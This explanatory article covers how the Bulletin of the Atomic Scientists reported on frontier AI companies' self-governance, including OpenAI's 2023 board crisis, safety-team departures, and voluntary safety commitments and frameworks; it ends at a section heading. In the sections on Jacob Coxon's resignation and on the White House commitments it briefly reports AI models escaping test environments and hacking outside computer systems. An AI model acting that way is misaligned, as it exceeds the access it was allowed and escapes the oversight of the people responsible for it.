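# How the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covers frontier AI companies and their self-governance

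## What is the Bulletin, and how does it write about AI companies?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is an American nonprofit magazine and website about man-made threats to human survival. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded it in Chicago in 1945, after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the Bulletin's *About us*, the founders wanted fellow scientists to help shape national and international policy and the public to understand what the bombings meant. They also expected the bomb to be only the first of many dangers from modern science. The Bulletin now covers nuclear weapons, climate change, and "disruptive technologies," a category that includes artificial intelligence.

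The Doomsday Clock first appeared on the cover in 1947, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Journal overview*. Midnight stands for global catastrophe. The Science and Security Board, a group of specialists in nuclear risk, climate and technology, sets the time each year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), dated 27 January, the board moved the Clock from 89 seconds to 85, closer to midnight than ever before. The website still showed 85 seconds in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) issue. The time is a single judgement about all threats together, so it doesn't show how many of those four seconds are due to AI. Daniel Holz, the University of Chicago physicist who chaired the board in 2025, said the Clock's purpose was to start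 "a global conversation", in a press release by Dombovari (2025), *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight*.

The Bulletin publishes staff articles, articles by outside contributors and the yearly Clock statement. Only the Clock statement sets out a collective position, and that position is the board's, not the newsroom's. Readers nevertheless often quote "the Bulletin" as if it had one opinion. In the Columbia Journalism Review interview *Q&A* (2023), the Bulletin's John Mecklin said that staff and contributors had always held a variety of views, "some conflicting". A staff article is therefore backed by the newsroom's reporting but doesn't commit the Bulletin to its argument, and outside contributors speak only for themselves.

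The site's labels don't reliably distinguish staff pieces from outside contributions, so readers need to check the byline. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) is labeled "Analysis". So is *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026), although François Diaz-Maurin edits for the Bulletin and Mecklin had run it for twelve years. Herbert Lin is harder to classify because he writes under his own name but also belongs to the board that sets the Doomsday Clock. The Bulletin's *artificial intelligence* topic page lists staff pieces alongside memos to President Trump, including one in which Walter Scheirer urges policies aimed at real rather than speculative concerns.

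Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Self-governance means the rules, boards, tests and promises a company uses to limit its own conduct without being legally required to. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

### The extinction warning of May 2023

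On 30 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern AI. The statement was deliberately short because, as Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times, a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. CJR noted that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it.

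Sara Goudarzi answered the warning in the Bulletin the same day (Goudarzi, 2023). A Bulletin newsletter lists her as disruptive technologies editor and introduces her review of how Big Tech "redefined governance" in 2025 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Her reply is only a few paragraphs long, but it contains an argument that critics of the companies still use.

Goudarzi separates the obvious, present worries about AI (misinformation, bias, plagiarism, copyright disputes and influence on politics) from "more hypothetical, science fictionish possibilities", such as systems that develop human-like abilities and use them for harm. Goudarzi observes that the people building the technology are often the ones who raise the hypothetical worries, and asks why they still release it and keep improving it. Goudarzi argues that AI, unlike a tsunami, is made by people who can stop making it,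 so if they are truly frightened, "maybe it's time to put the brakes on". Two months earlier, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

As an alternative, Goudarzi suggests that the loudest voices may not be the ones describing the technology's current abilities most clearly. In support, the article quotes Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who tweeted that "the AI bros scream 'Look a monster!'" to distract everyone from data theft, wasteful energy use, the scaling of biases and the pollution of the information ecosystem.

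Goudarzi argues that if the executives mean what they say, they should stop, and that if they carry on, one may doubt their sincerity or their judgment. This is a strong argument against a company that asks for trust because it is candid about the danger, since a company can easily be candid and still ship its product on schedule. But Goudarzi does not consider that an executive can believe the danger is real and still build, expecting that rivals will build regardless and that one company's restraint would change nothing. That position may be self-serving, but it is coherent, and it supports rules that bind every company at once. Altman had recently asked Congress to regulate the technology, and the companies' later calls for binding law rest on similar reasoning.

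Bender's charge is about motive, but a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. The charge also fits some signatories much better than others. Hinton, for example, signed as an emeritus professor and had no product to launch. Neither the tweet nor the article gives evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from other dangers.

Three years later, Lennard (2026) repeated the accusation in The Intercept, in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, naming data centers and AI in warfare as the neglected harms and the executives' growing wealth as the motive. A day later, in *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) reported for TIME on warnings from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and on Jacob Coxon's resignation, which had drawn attention to AI safety. The distraction theory makes it harder to explain why someone would give up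 a job over a risk than why a chief executive would sign a statement about it and stay in the job.

### "They predict text"

Goudarzi closes by claiming that large language models, the text-producing programs behind products like ChatGPT, "aren't very good at innovating". In Goudarzi's account, they predict text from patterns without understanding or knowledge, so they often produce errors in an authoritative tone.

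It is still fair to say that language models begin their training by predicting text. The remark about innovation was defensible for the models of May 2023, but it is wrong for those of late 2026, which have proved new mathematical theorems. Predicting text therefore doesn't imply that a model cannot produce anything new.

The complaint about errors has held up better. In January 2026 the Science and Security Board still wrote of "lingering concerns" about the models' accuracy and their tendency to hallucinate, or present falsehoods as facts. People who agree on every benchmark can still disagree about whether a system that proves theorems *understands* them. But that question matters little to the dispute over the extinction warning, because a system's danger depends on what it can do and what people connect it to. A model with no understanding in Goudarzi's sense could still help someone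 design a pathogen.

### The editor's view

A week after the warning, the Columbia Journalism Review asked Mecklin, then the Bulletin's editor in chief, what he made of it. He had taken the top editorial post in January 2014 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *John Mecklin to succeed Mindy Kay Bricker as Editor*, 2013) and held it until 2026, when the Bulletin announced that he was stepping down (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Sharon Weinberger has since replaced him.

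Mecklin played the article down, saying Goudarzi had "simply said the statement had been issued" and mentioned that people differ about the dangers. That undersells the article, because Goudarzi also asked in her own voice why the companies kept releasing the technology, and the suggestion about brakes was her own. Mecklin told CJR that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the downsides seriously and begin "crafting management regimes" for AI. By that test, their usefulness depends on whether legislators act and hardly at all on whether Altman or Hassabis is sincere.

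The interviewer, Mike Laws, then asked about an awkward parallel. Goudarzi had criticised people for sounding the alarm about their own creation, but the Bulletin's founders had done the same. Mecklin replied that he saw no discontinuity and pointed to the Bulletin's range of opinion, citing a Newsweek article that its own chief executive had co-written that May, headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". The article is a good example of that range, but it doesn't answer Laws's question. A better answer would have been that the founders warned the public after the bomb had fallen and worked to control it, whereas the executives of 2023 were warning about a product they were still improving and selling.

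Mecklin was cautious about presenting AI as an existential threat. He had earlier told a climate-journalism project that the Bulletin covers "the most important things first and most strongly". In 2020 he estimated that about 40 percent of its attention went to nuclear issues and 40 percent to climate, and described disruptive technologies as a "threat multiplier" for both. In 2023 he said that experts differed significantly over whether artificial general intelligence would ever arrive, and how soon. He used the term to mean machine superintelligence of the kind that might threaten humanity. He added that members of the Science and Security Board had discussed those differences.

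### The Clock statements on AI, 2024 to 2026

The discussion influenced the next statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024). In its technology section, the board wrote that models such as GPT-4 had led "some respected experts" to worry about existential risk. It called the point "highly contested" and included the opposing view that such risk is speculative and "distracts from real and immediate" dangers. The opposing view matches Bender's complaint, without the insult, and the board reported it without endorsing it.

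The board added its own argument that AI can pose a physical threat only if it is linked to devices that can change the physical world. On this view, connecting ChatGPT to the nuclear launch button would create an existential threat, but the threat would come from the nuclear weapons and the bad human decision to make the connection. The argument is a useful corrective to the idea that a program is dangerous simply because it is clever. But it is less reassuring than it seems, because a model that can write to people or operate a computer already has a link to the physical world, and nobody has to make a single conspicuous bad decision to create that link.

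By 2025 the dispute over extinction had dropped out of the main statement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025) instead discussed AI's use in military targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East, its possible use in designing biological weapons without countermeasures, and its role in spreading false information. In 2026 the board listed "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" alongside nuclear war and climate change among the "apocalyptic dangers", which seems to give AI more prominence, but the paragraph on AI still didn't address the dispute over extinction. It opened by noting that the models' growing sophistication, together with doubts about their accuracy, had caused "significant public debate" about potential risks, then turned to military use, government policy and disinformation. That opening was vaguer than the 2024 wording, although the models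 had improved a great deal in between. The technology section also became a little less emphatic about disinformation, the subject on which the board has been surest. In 2024 it said it was "abundantly clear" that AI could "vastly accelerate" the corruption of information, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) called this only "clear" and omitted "vastly".

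Board members have been blunter when speaking for themselves. In September 2026 Holz called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared its power to the atom's, according to *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Slovic and Lin stayed closer to the 2024 reasoning, arguing in October that existing AI could help bring on a nuclear war, even without superintelligence, by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis.

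The board's tone changed most when it wrote about governments. In 2024 it wrote that, "fortunately", many countries were starting to regulate AI, and it cited the European Union's proposed rules, President Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries had endorsed. By 2026 President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the board condemned a "dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety".

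The board has written very little about the companies. The 2024 technology section appeared two months after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman, but it does not mention the episode. It says that some private-sector actors hold power through their control of social media, AI and satellite internet, but its example is Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. The main statement of 2025 names no AI company. In 2026 the board noted that "AI industry lobbyists", along with the US government, were pressing the European Union to delay or roll back parts of its AI Act. Two of the remedies it proposed that year concern AI. One is to reduce the chance that anyone uses AI to create biological threats, and the other is for the United States, Russia and China to hold talks about its military use. Both are tasks for states, and neither calls for a company to change how it trains, tests or releases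 a model.

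## What did the Bulletin say about OpenAI's board crisis, and what happened next?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The dismissal is still the best-known attempt by a frontier AI company's board to overrule its management, and it grew out of OpenAI's unusual corporate structure.

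OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and later added a for-profit arm, which took in billions of dollars from investors, much of it from Microsoft. The nonprofit's board controlled both, and Microsoft could not outvote the directors. The board had a duty to the nonprofit's charitable purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) benefits humanity.

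That made the board a form of self-governance. OpenAI chose to put a charity in charge of a business, though no law required this, and Altman could point to the arrangement when people asked who would stop him. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023, as WIRED recalled in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. *OpenAI #16*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a 2026 New Yorker history that describes an earlier and looser check, in which Altman had agreed to resign if two colleagues both thought it necessary. One of them, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, called the pact informal. The board was alarmed to learn that its chief executive had more or less appointed a second board of his own.

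At noon on Friday 17 November, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, asked Altman to join a video meeting, where the board dismissed him. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but planned to keep him on staff, Fortune (2023) reported the next day; he resigned within hours. By Monday OpenAI had its second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team. More than 500 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever joined the threat and tweeted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave, and Fortune (2023) judged a few days later that the prospect of that exodus had ended the revolt. Altman returned on Tuesday 21 November.

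### "A tale of two camps"

The Bulletin's staff account was *A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023). It is dated 20 November but describes Altman's return on the 21st, so the Bulletin must have updated it. It had done so by the 23rd, when its newsletter included "(and return to)" in the headline (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). Parts of the earlier version remain. The first paragraph describes Shear's appointment as laying to rest the rumors of Altman's return, then reports that he returned, and a line near the end still describes it as "still unclear who will land where".

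Goudarzi did little original reporting here and openly relies on other outlets. Her explanation of the split comes from The Atlantic, where Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described a power struggle between "two ideological extremes": techno-optimists who wanted rapid commercialization, and people who saw AI as an existential risk requiring extreme caution. She cites a New York Times report that Sutskever was growing alarmed about the technology and thought Altman was paying too little attention to its possible harms. She also cites CNBC's observation that people with backgrounds in business and technology had replaced academics and researchers on the board. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

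Goudarzi is wrong by one person when she writes that new members "replaced those who had voted to oust him". Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, voted for the removal, and she writes a few paragraphs later that he kept his seat. The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. As the history site Neuron Makers explains, the majority therefore needed all four of the others: Sutskever, D'Angelo, and the researchers Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

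The slip matters because D'Angelo doesn't fit well into a story of two camps. His company ran a chatbot product that competed with OpenAI's, so he was unlikely to side with people who feared commercialization. Goudarzi also quotes the board's statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which gives a reason other than ideology. She writes that the cause was unclear, but the headline and most of the borrowed material suggest it was a clash of beliefs.

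Goudarzi is less careful about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had called in May 2023 for ways to govern it, and she remarks, without citing a source, that "The idea is not currently grounded in research." That was fair in 2023 if she meant that no one had shown how to build such a system. But OpenAI had had a team researching how to control one since July, and a reader who thinks the idea is fantasy will struggle to see why any director would risk the company over it. Two years later, she treated the related question of human-level AI as an open dispute. In *Introduction*, the opening note to a magazine issue, Goudarzi (2025) presented both the view that such AI will arrive soon and the view that current methods cannot be scaled that far, and quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge on the lack of consensus about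 the next decade.

Goudarzi ends the 2023 article by advising people to focus on responsible research and deployment that minimizes harm to workers, the environment and society, rather than on "hysteria over individuals". She supports this with a tweet from Nasrin Mostafazadeh, an AI scientist and startup founder, who pointed out that no single company or person had produced the recent progress in AI.

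This is a reasonable complaint about that weekend's gossip, but it misses much of the lesson of the crisis. Responsible deployment depends on somebody having the power to insist on it, and the crisis had just tested whether OpenAI's board had that power. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told WIRED. Strictly speaking, the directors could fire Altman, and on the Friday they did, but they had no hold over the staff, whose skills made up much of the company's value and who had a standing offer from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Had the staff left, the board would have kept its authority over a nearly empty company while the same people built similar models at Microsoft, with no safety board above them. Goudarzi even reports the market's reaction, with Microsoft's shares falling 1.7 percent on the Friday and rising 2.1 percent,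 to a record, on the Monday, after it hired Altman.

Other writers drew that lesson at the time. The opinion article *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, in Scientific American, called the outcome a dark day when the rich and powerful crushed people unwilling to pursue technological progress at all costs. A contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, wrote that the turmoil "highlighted the shortcomings of self-regulation". The Bulletin took up corporate power later. In October 2025, it announced *The AI Power Trip*, a year-long project on how the people and organizations developing AI are gaining control over governance, information, energy and the military. The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the 2023 call for a pause, funded the project.

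### The board's reasons

For months the directors explained almost nothing. Then in May 2024 Toner said that Altman had given the board no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch and had provided it with misleading information, as Lazzaro (2024) reported for Fortune in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*. Toner was on the losing side of the dispute, and by then Altman had regained his board seat after an investigation. But her account matches the board's original statement much better than the story of two camps does. Whatever directors believe about extinction, they are not supervising their company's most important product if they learn of it when everyone else does.

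Later reporting by The Wall Street Journal supported the same conclusion. In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz concluded that if the Journal's reporting was accurate, any responsible board would have voted to remove Altman, though he agreed that this one had prepared and communicated badly. TIME had earlier reported, citing people familiar with the board's thinking, that senior OpenAI leaders had informed the decision, and that the directors therefore expected more support inside the company than they got.

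A board is a weak safeguard if it can stand up to a popular chief executive only when its directors are very skilled. One could blame these directors rather than the structure, since a board with its evidence ready to publish might well have kept more of the staff. But the employees and Microsoft would have had the same reasons to want Altman back.

### The Superalignment team and its 20 percent

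The split The Atlantic described was still real, and it reopened among the staff in 2024. In July 2023 OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways within four years to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quoted that passage when OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

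Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other in the middle of that month. Sutskever did not publicly cite a disagreement as his reason, but Leike did. In posts collected in the forum thread *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we finally reached a breaking point". He thought the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, published in Lawfare, Salib (2024) wrote that OpenAI and its competitors were racing to build systems as capable and autonomous as possible.

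The dispute that followed was about computing power. OpenAI had promised that it was "dedicating 20 percent of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" (quoted in Futurism), but Leike's posts suggested that safety work had been running short of compute. When US senators asked in 2024 whether OpenAI would honor the promise, the company said it was doing so, but that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to a single team.

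OpenAI's reply is partly justified. The announcement also called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute, so the 20 percent never clearly belonged to Leike's group. But the stated purpose was to align superintelligence, that is, to make such a system do what people intend. "AI safety", the phrase in the reply, is much broader and can include everyday work on making a current chatbot behave.

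The promise was also less generous than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If OpenAI's total capacity grew tenfold, that share would be only 2 percent of the new total. And because OpenAI set no yearly minimum, it could give Leike's team very little in 2024 and still meet the commitment by 2027. Most people understood the promise to be simpler than this, and OpenAI did little to correct them.

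### Leaving, and being free to say why

Others left OpenAI besides the two team leaders. In May, Fortune (2024) wrote that William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had left earlier that year and that OpenAI had reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more, including John Schulman, the cofounder who had been due to take over the Superalignment work. Their reasons surely varied, and people often change jobs in a booming industry, but Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. Todor Markov, one of the eight, later stated in a court declaration that OpenAI's charter had served as "a smokescreen" to attract and keep idealistic staff.

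Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer described these events as part of a familiar corporate pattern in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (June 2024). In this pattern, a company first favors its safety team, then loses enthusiasm as commercial pressure grows, and finally disbands the team while declaring that its work is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI's later answer to the senators about safety efforts "across our company" closely fits this description.

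Some of those who left could not speak freely because OpenAI's exit paperwork barred them from criticizing the company and gave it power over shares they had already earned. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI apologized, dropped the non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork, and released most former staff from them. It said it had never taken anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, the threat of such a large loss can keep people quiet.

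On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues argued that staff should stay free to take their concerns to the public until companies offer an adequate process for raising them. They also argued, in a passage the policy group LawAI quotes, that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not illegal. In July OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements violated federal protections, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with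 six colleagues from both parties, and California enacted its own whistleblower provisions.

The Bulletin's tag page for Altman lists "A tale of two camps" and one article by Sarah Kreps. The page doesn't show how much the magazine has published on researchers' departures, because tag pages are poor indexes and an article about the departures might not be tagged with Altman's name.

### The structure that replaced the old one

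GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* reported that in May 2024, as the departures mounted, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on the risks of powerful AI. Altman was initially a member but left the committee later that year.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed moving control of its business from the nonprofit to a for-profit company, leaving the nonprofit to pursue charity in fields such as health care and education. In the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), lawyers, nonprofit groups and former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose the plan. They argued that the charity's mission was never to build AGI but to see that AGI benefits humanity, and that it would lose its means of doing so if it gave up control.

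In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls it. Common Dreams reported that the foundation's stake is worth $130 billion, and that the consumer group Public Citizen thought the deal would "entrench unaccountable leadership".

*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press article, reports that the safety committee has four members and can delay or halt the release of a model. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the foundation's board but may attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. In its agreements with the two attorneys general, OpenAI promised to put safety decisions before financial ones.

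This power is in some ways easier to use than the one the directors had in 2023. Holding back a model for a month doesn't force staff to choose between the board and a leader they like, and two state officials now have an agreement they can enforce. But the other three committee members also sit on OpenAI's board, and Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it blocks dangerous releases or never objects. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, one of OpenAI's sharper critics, was "cautiously optimistic" but said the commitments might "just be the words on paper".

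People have joined as well as left. According to Semafor, Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's safety team in September 2026 while warning of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a more cautious company. Before leaving, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. One was that OpenAI keep its pledge to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

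On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over that kind of competition. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, which he said were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his post, which reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). That summer both companies had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and got into real computer systems.

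Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, rather than on safety research, so he was leaving the work that he now called reckless. He told Axios (Mills 2026, *Scoop*) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares there would have vested, though he kept equity in OpenAI. Giving up those shares answers the suspicion that he was talking up Anthropic's value. His short time there also limits what he can testify to, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He was worried about the future, because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

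Coxon objected to the race, which a safety committee at one company can do little about. Toner, by contrast, accused a chief executive of misleading his board, and Leike accused a company of neglecting work it had promised to do. Better directors could in principle have corrected either fault.

Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time senior people who were staying at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in Fortune, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Within a week, the heads of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown, Hiscott and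 Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81*.

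## What did the companies promise, and have the promises held?

Jacob Coxon expected that companies racing each other would cut corners. The companies' own promises are a good way to check this, because since 2023 they have put in writing how they will test and protect their models and, in some cases, stop building them. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, made publicly to governments with no penalty for breaking them.

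At least one outside contributor has written in the Bulletin about what should come after such promises. In June 2024, Owen J. Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) discussed SB 1047, a California bill to make developers of the largest AI models take safety measures and report incidents. According to CSET's summary of the article, the bill shows how difficult it is to move on from a voluntary approach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In May 2023, Goudarzi had raised a more basic doubt, asking why executives who warn about their own product keep releasing it. The promises they made over the next three years partly explain why.

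### The White House commitments

Seven companies made the first set of promises at the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments. They would attack their own models to find dangerous behavior, and have outsiders do the same, a practice known as red-teaming. They would share what they learned about risks with governments and with one another. They would protect their model weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes this as treating the weights as core intellectual property. The official text, the White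 House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), acknowledges that systems may still have weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming", so the companies also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments were to help people recognize AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what the models can and cannot do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

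The commitments were loosely worded, and their scope was narrower than the headlines suggested. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and that it named GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 as part of that frontier. It therefore excluded every model then on sale. If "current" means the frontier at the time of each release, a company in second place could keep releasing models that the promise didn't cover. The September version compared each new model with the company's own best one, which closed that gap for the later signatories.

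The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Congress has still passed no general law to replace them, and Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI did not undo them, so by their own terms the commitments still apply.

### A score for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the signatories had done what they promised. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and looked for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

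The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3, ahead of Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3), while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13.3. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The average for that commitment is 17 percent in the abstract but 22.9 percent in the results section. The second figure can't be right, because with eleven zeros and no score above two thirds, the average must be below 21. Rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws was the next weakest area, at 34.4 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared nonpublic information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

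The average score shows that, a year and a half after the first companies signed, an outsider relying on the companies' own publications could confirm only about half of what they had promised. This doesn't mean the companies broke the other half, because the scores measure disclosure, and only the commitment on public reporting required disclosure. A company may protect its model weights well and have good reasons not to publish how.

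Some of the points were also easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them don't make models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them, but none met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

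The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 percent and the September group 44.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, a high score partly reflects things a company would have done anyway, so it is weak evidence that the promise changed the company's behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did differently because of it. Anthropic now does something similar on a page, last updated in July 2026, that describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, though this is the company's own account.

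One of the five indicators that OpenAI missed was empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection met. "Trust and safety" usually refers to staff who deal with misuse by customers, so OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team, and of the 20 percent of computing power it had promised for that work, is a related but separate failing. Later reporting still makes the low mark look deserved. According to the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), The New York Times revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

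### Seoul and the safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, days after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Unlike the White House list, these commitments could require a company to stop. The companies promised not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. According to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government's official account of the summit, the leading developers also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, unless they already had one.

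The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the one-sentence extinction warning, titled a newsletter *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists more organizations that had signed by February 2025. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted only twelve published frameworks later that year in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so at least four signatories had missed the deadline. METR had proposed such frameworks in 2023, and laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have them.

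A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The company names an ability that would be dangerous, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and chooses tests that should reveal it. It sets a threshold and writes down in advance which safeguards a model needs above it. Writing the rules early matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to discount evidence of danger.

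The weakness is that the same company usually runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, describes who makes the final decisions. At Google DeepMind, company councils review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the leadership and to the board's safety committee. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. The trust is the most independent of these, but it is still part of Anthropic's governance.

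OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. The new version lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided it says so publicly and judges that the overall risk of severe harm won't meaningfully rise. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's dangerous capabilities.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

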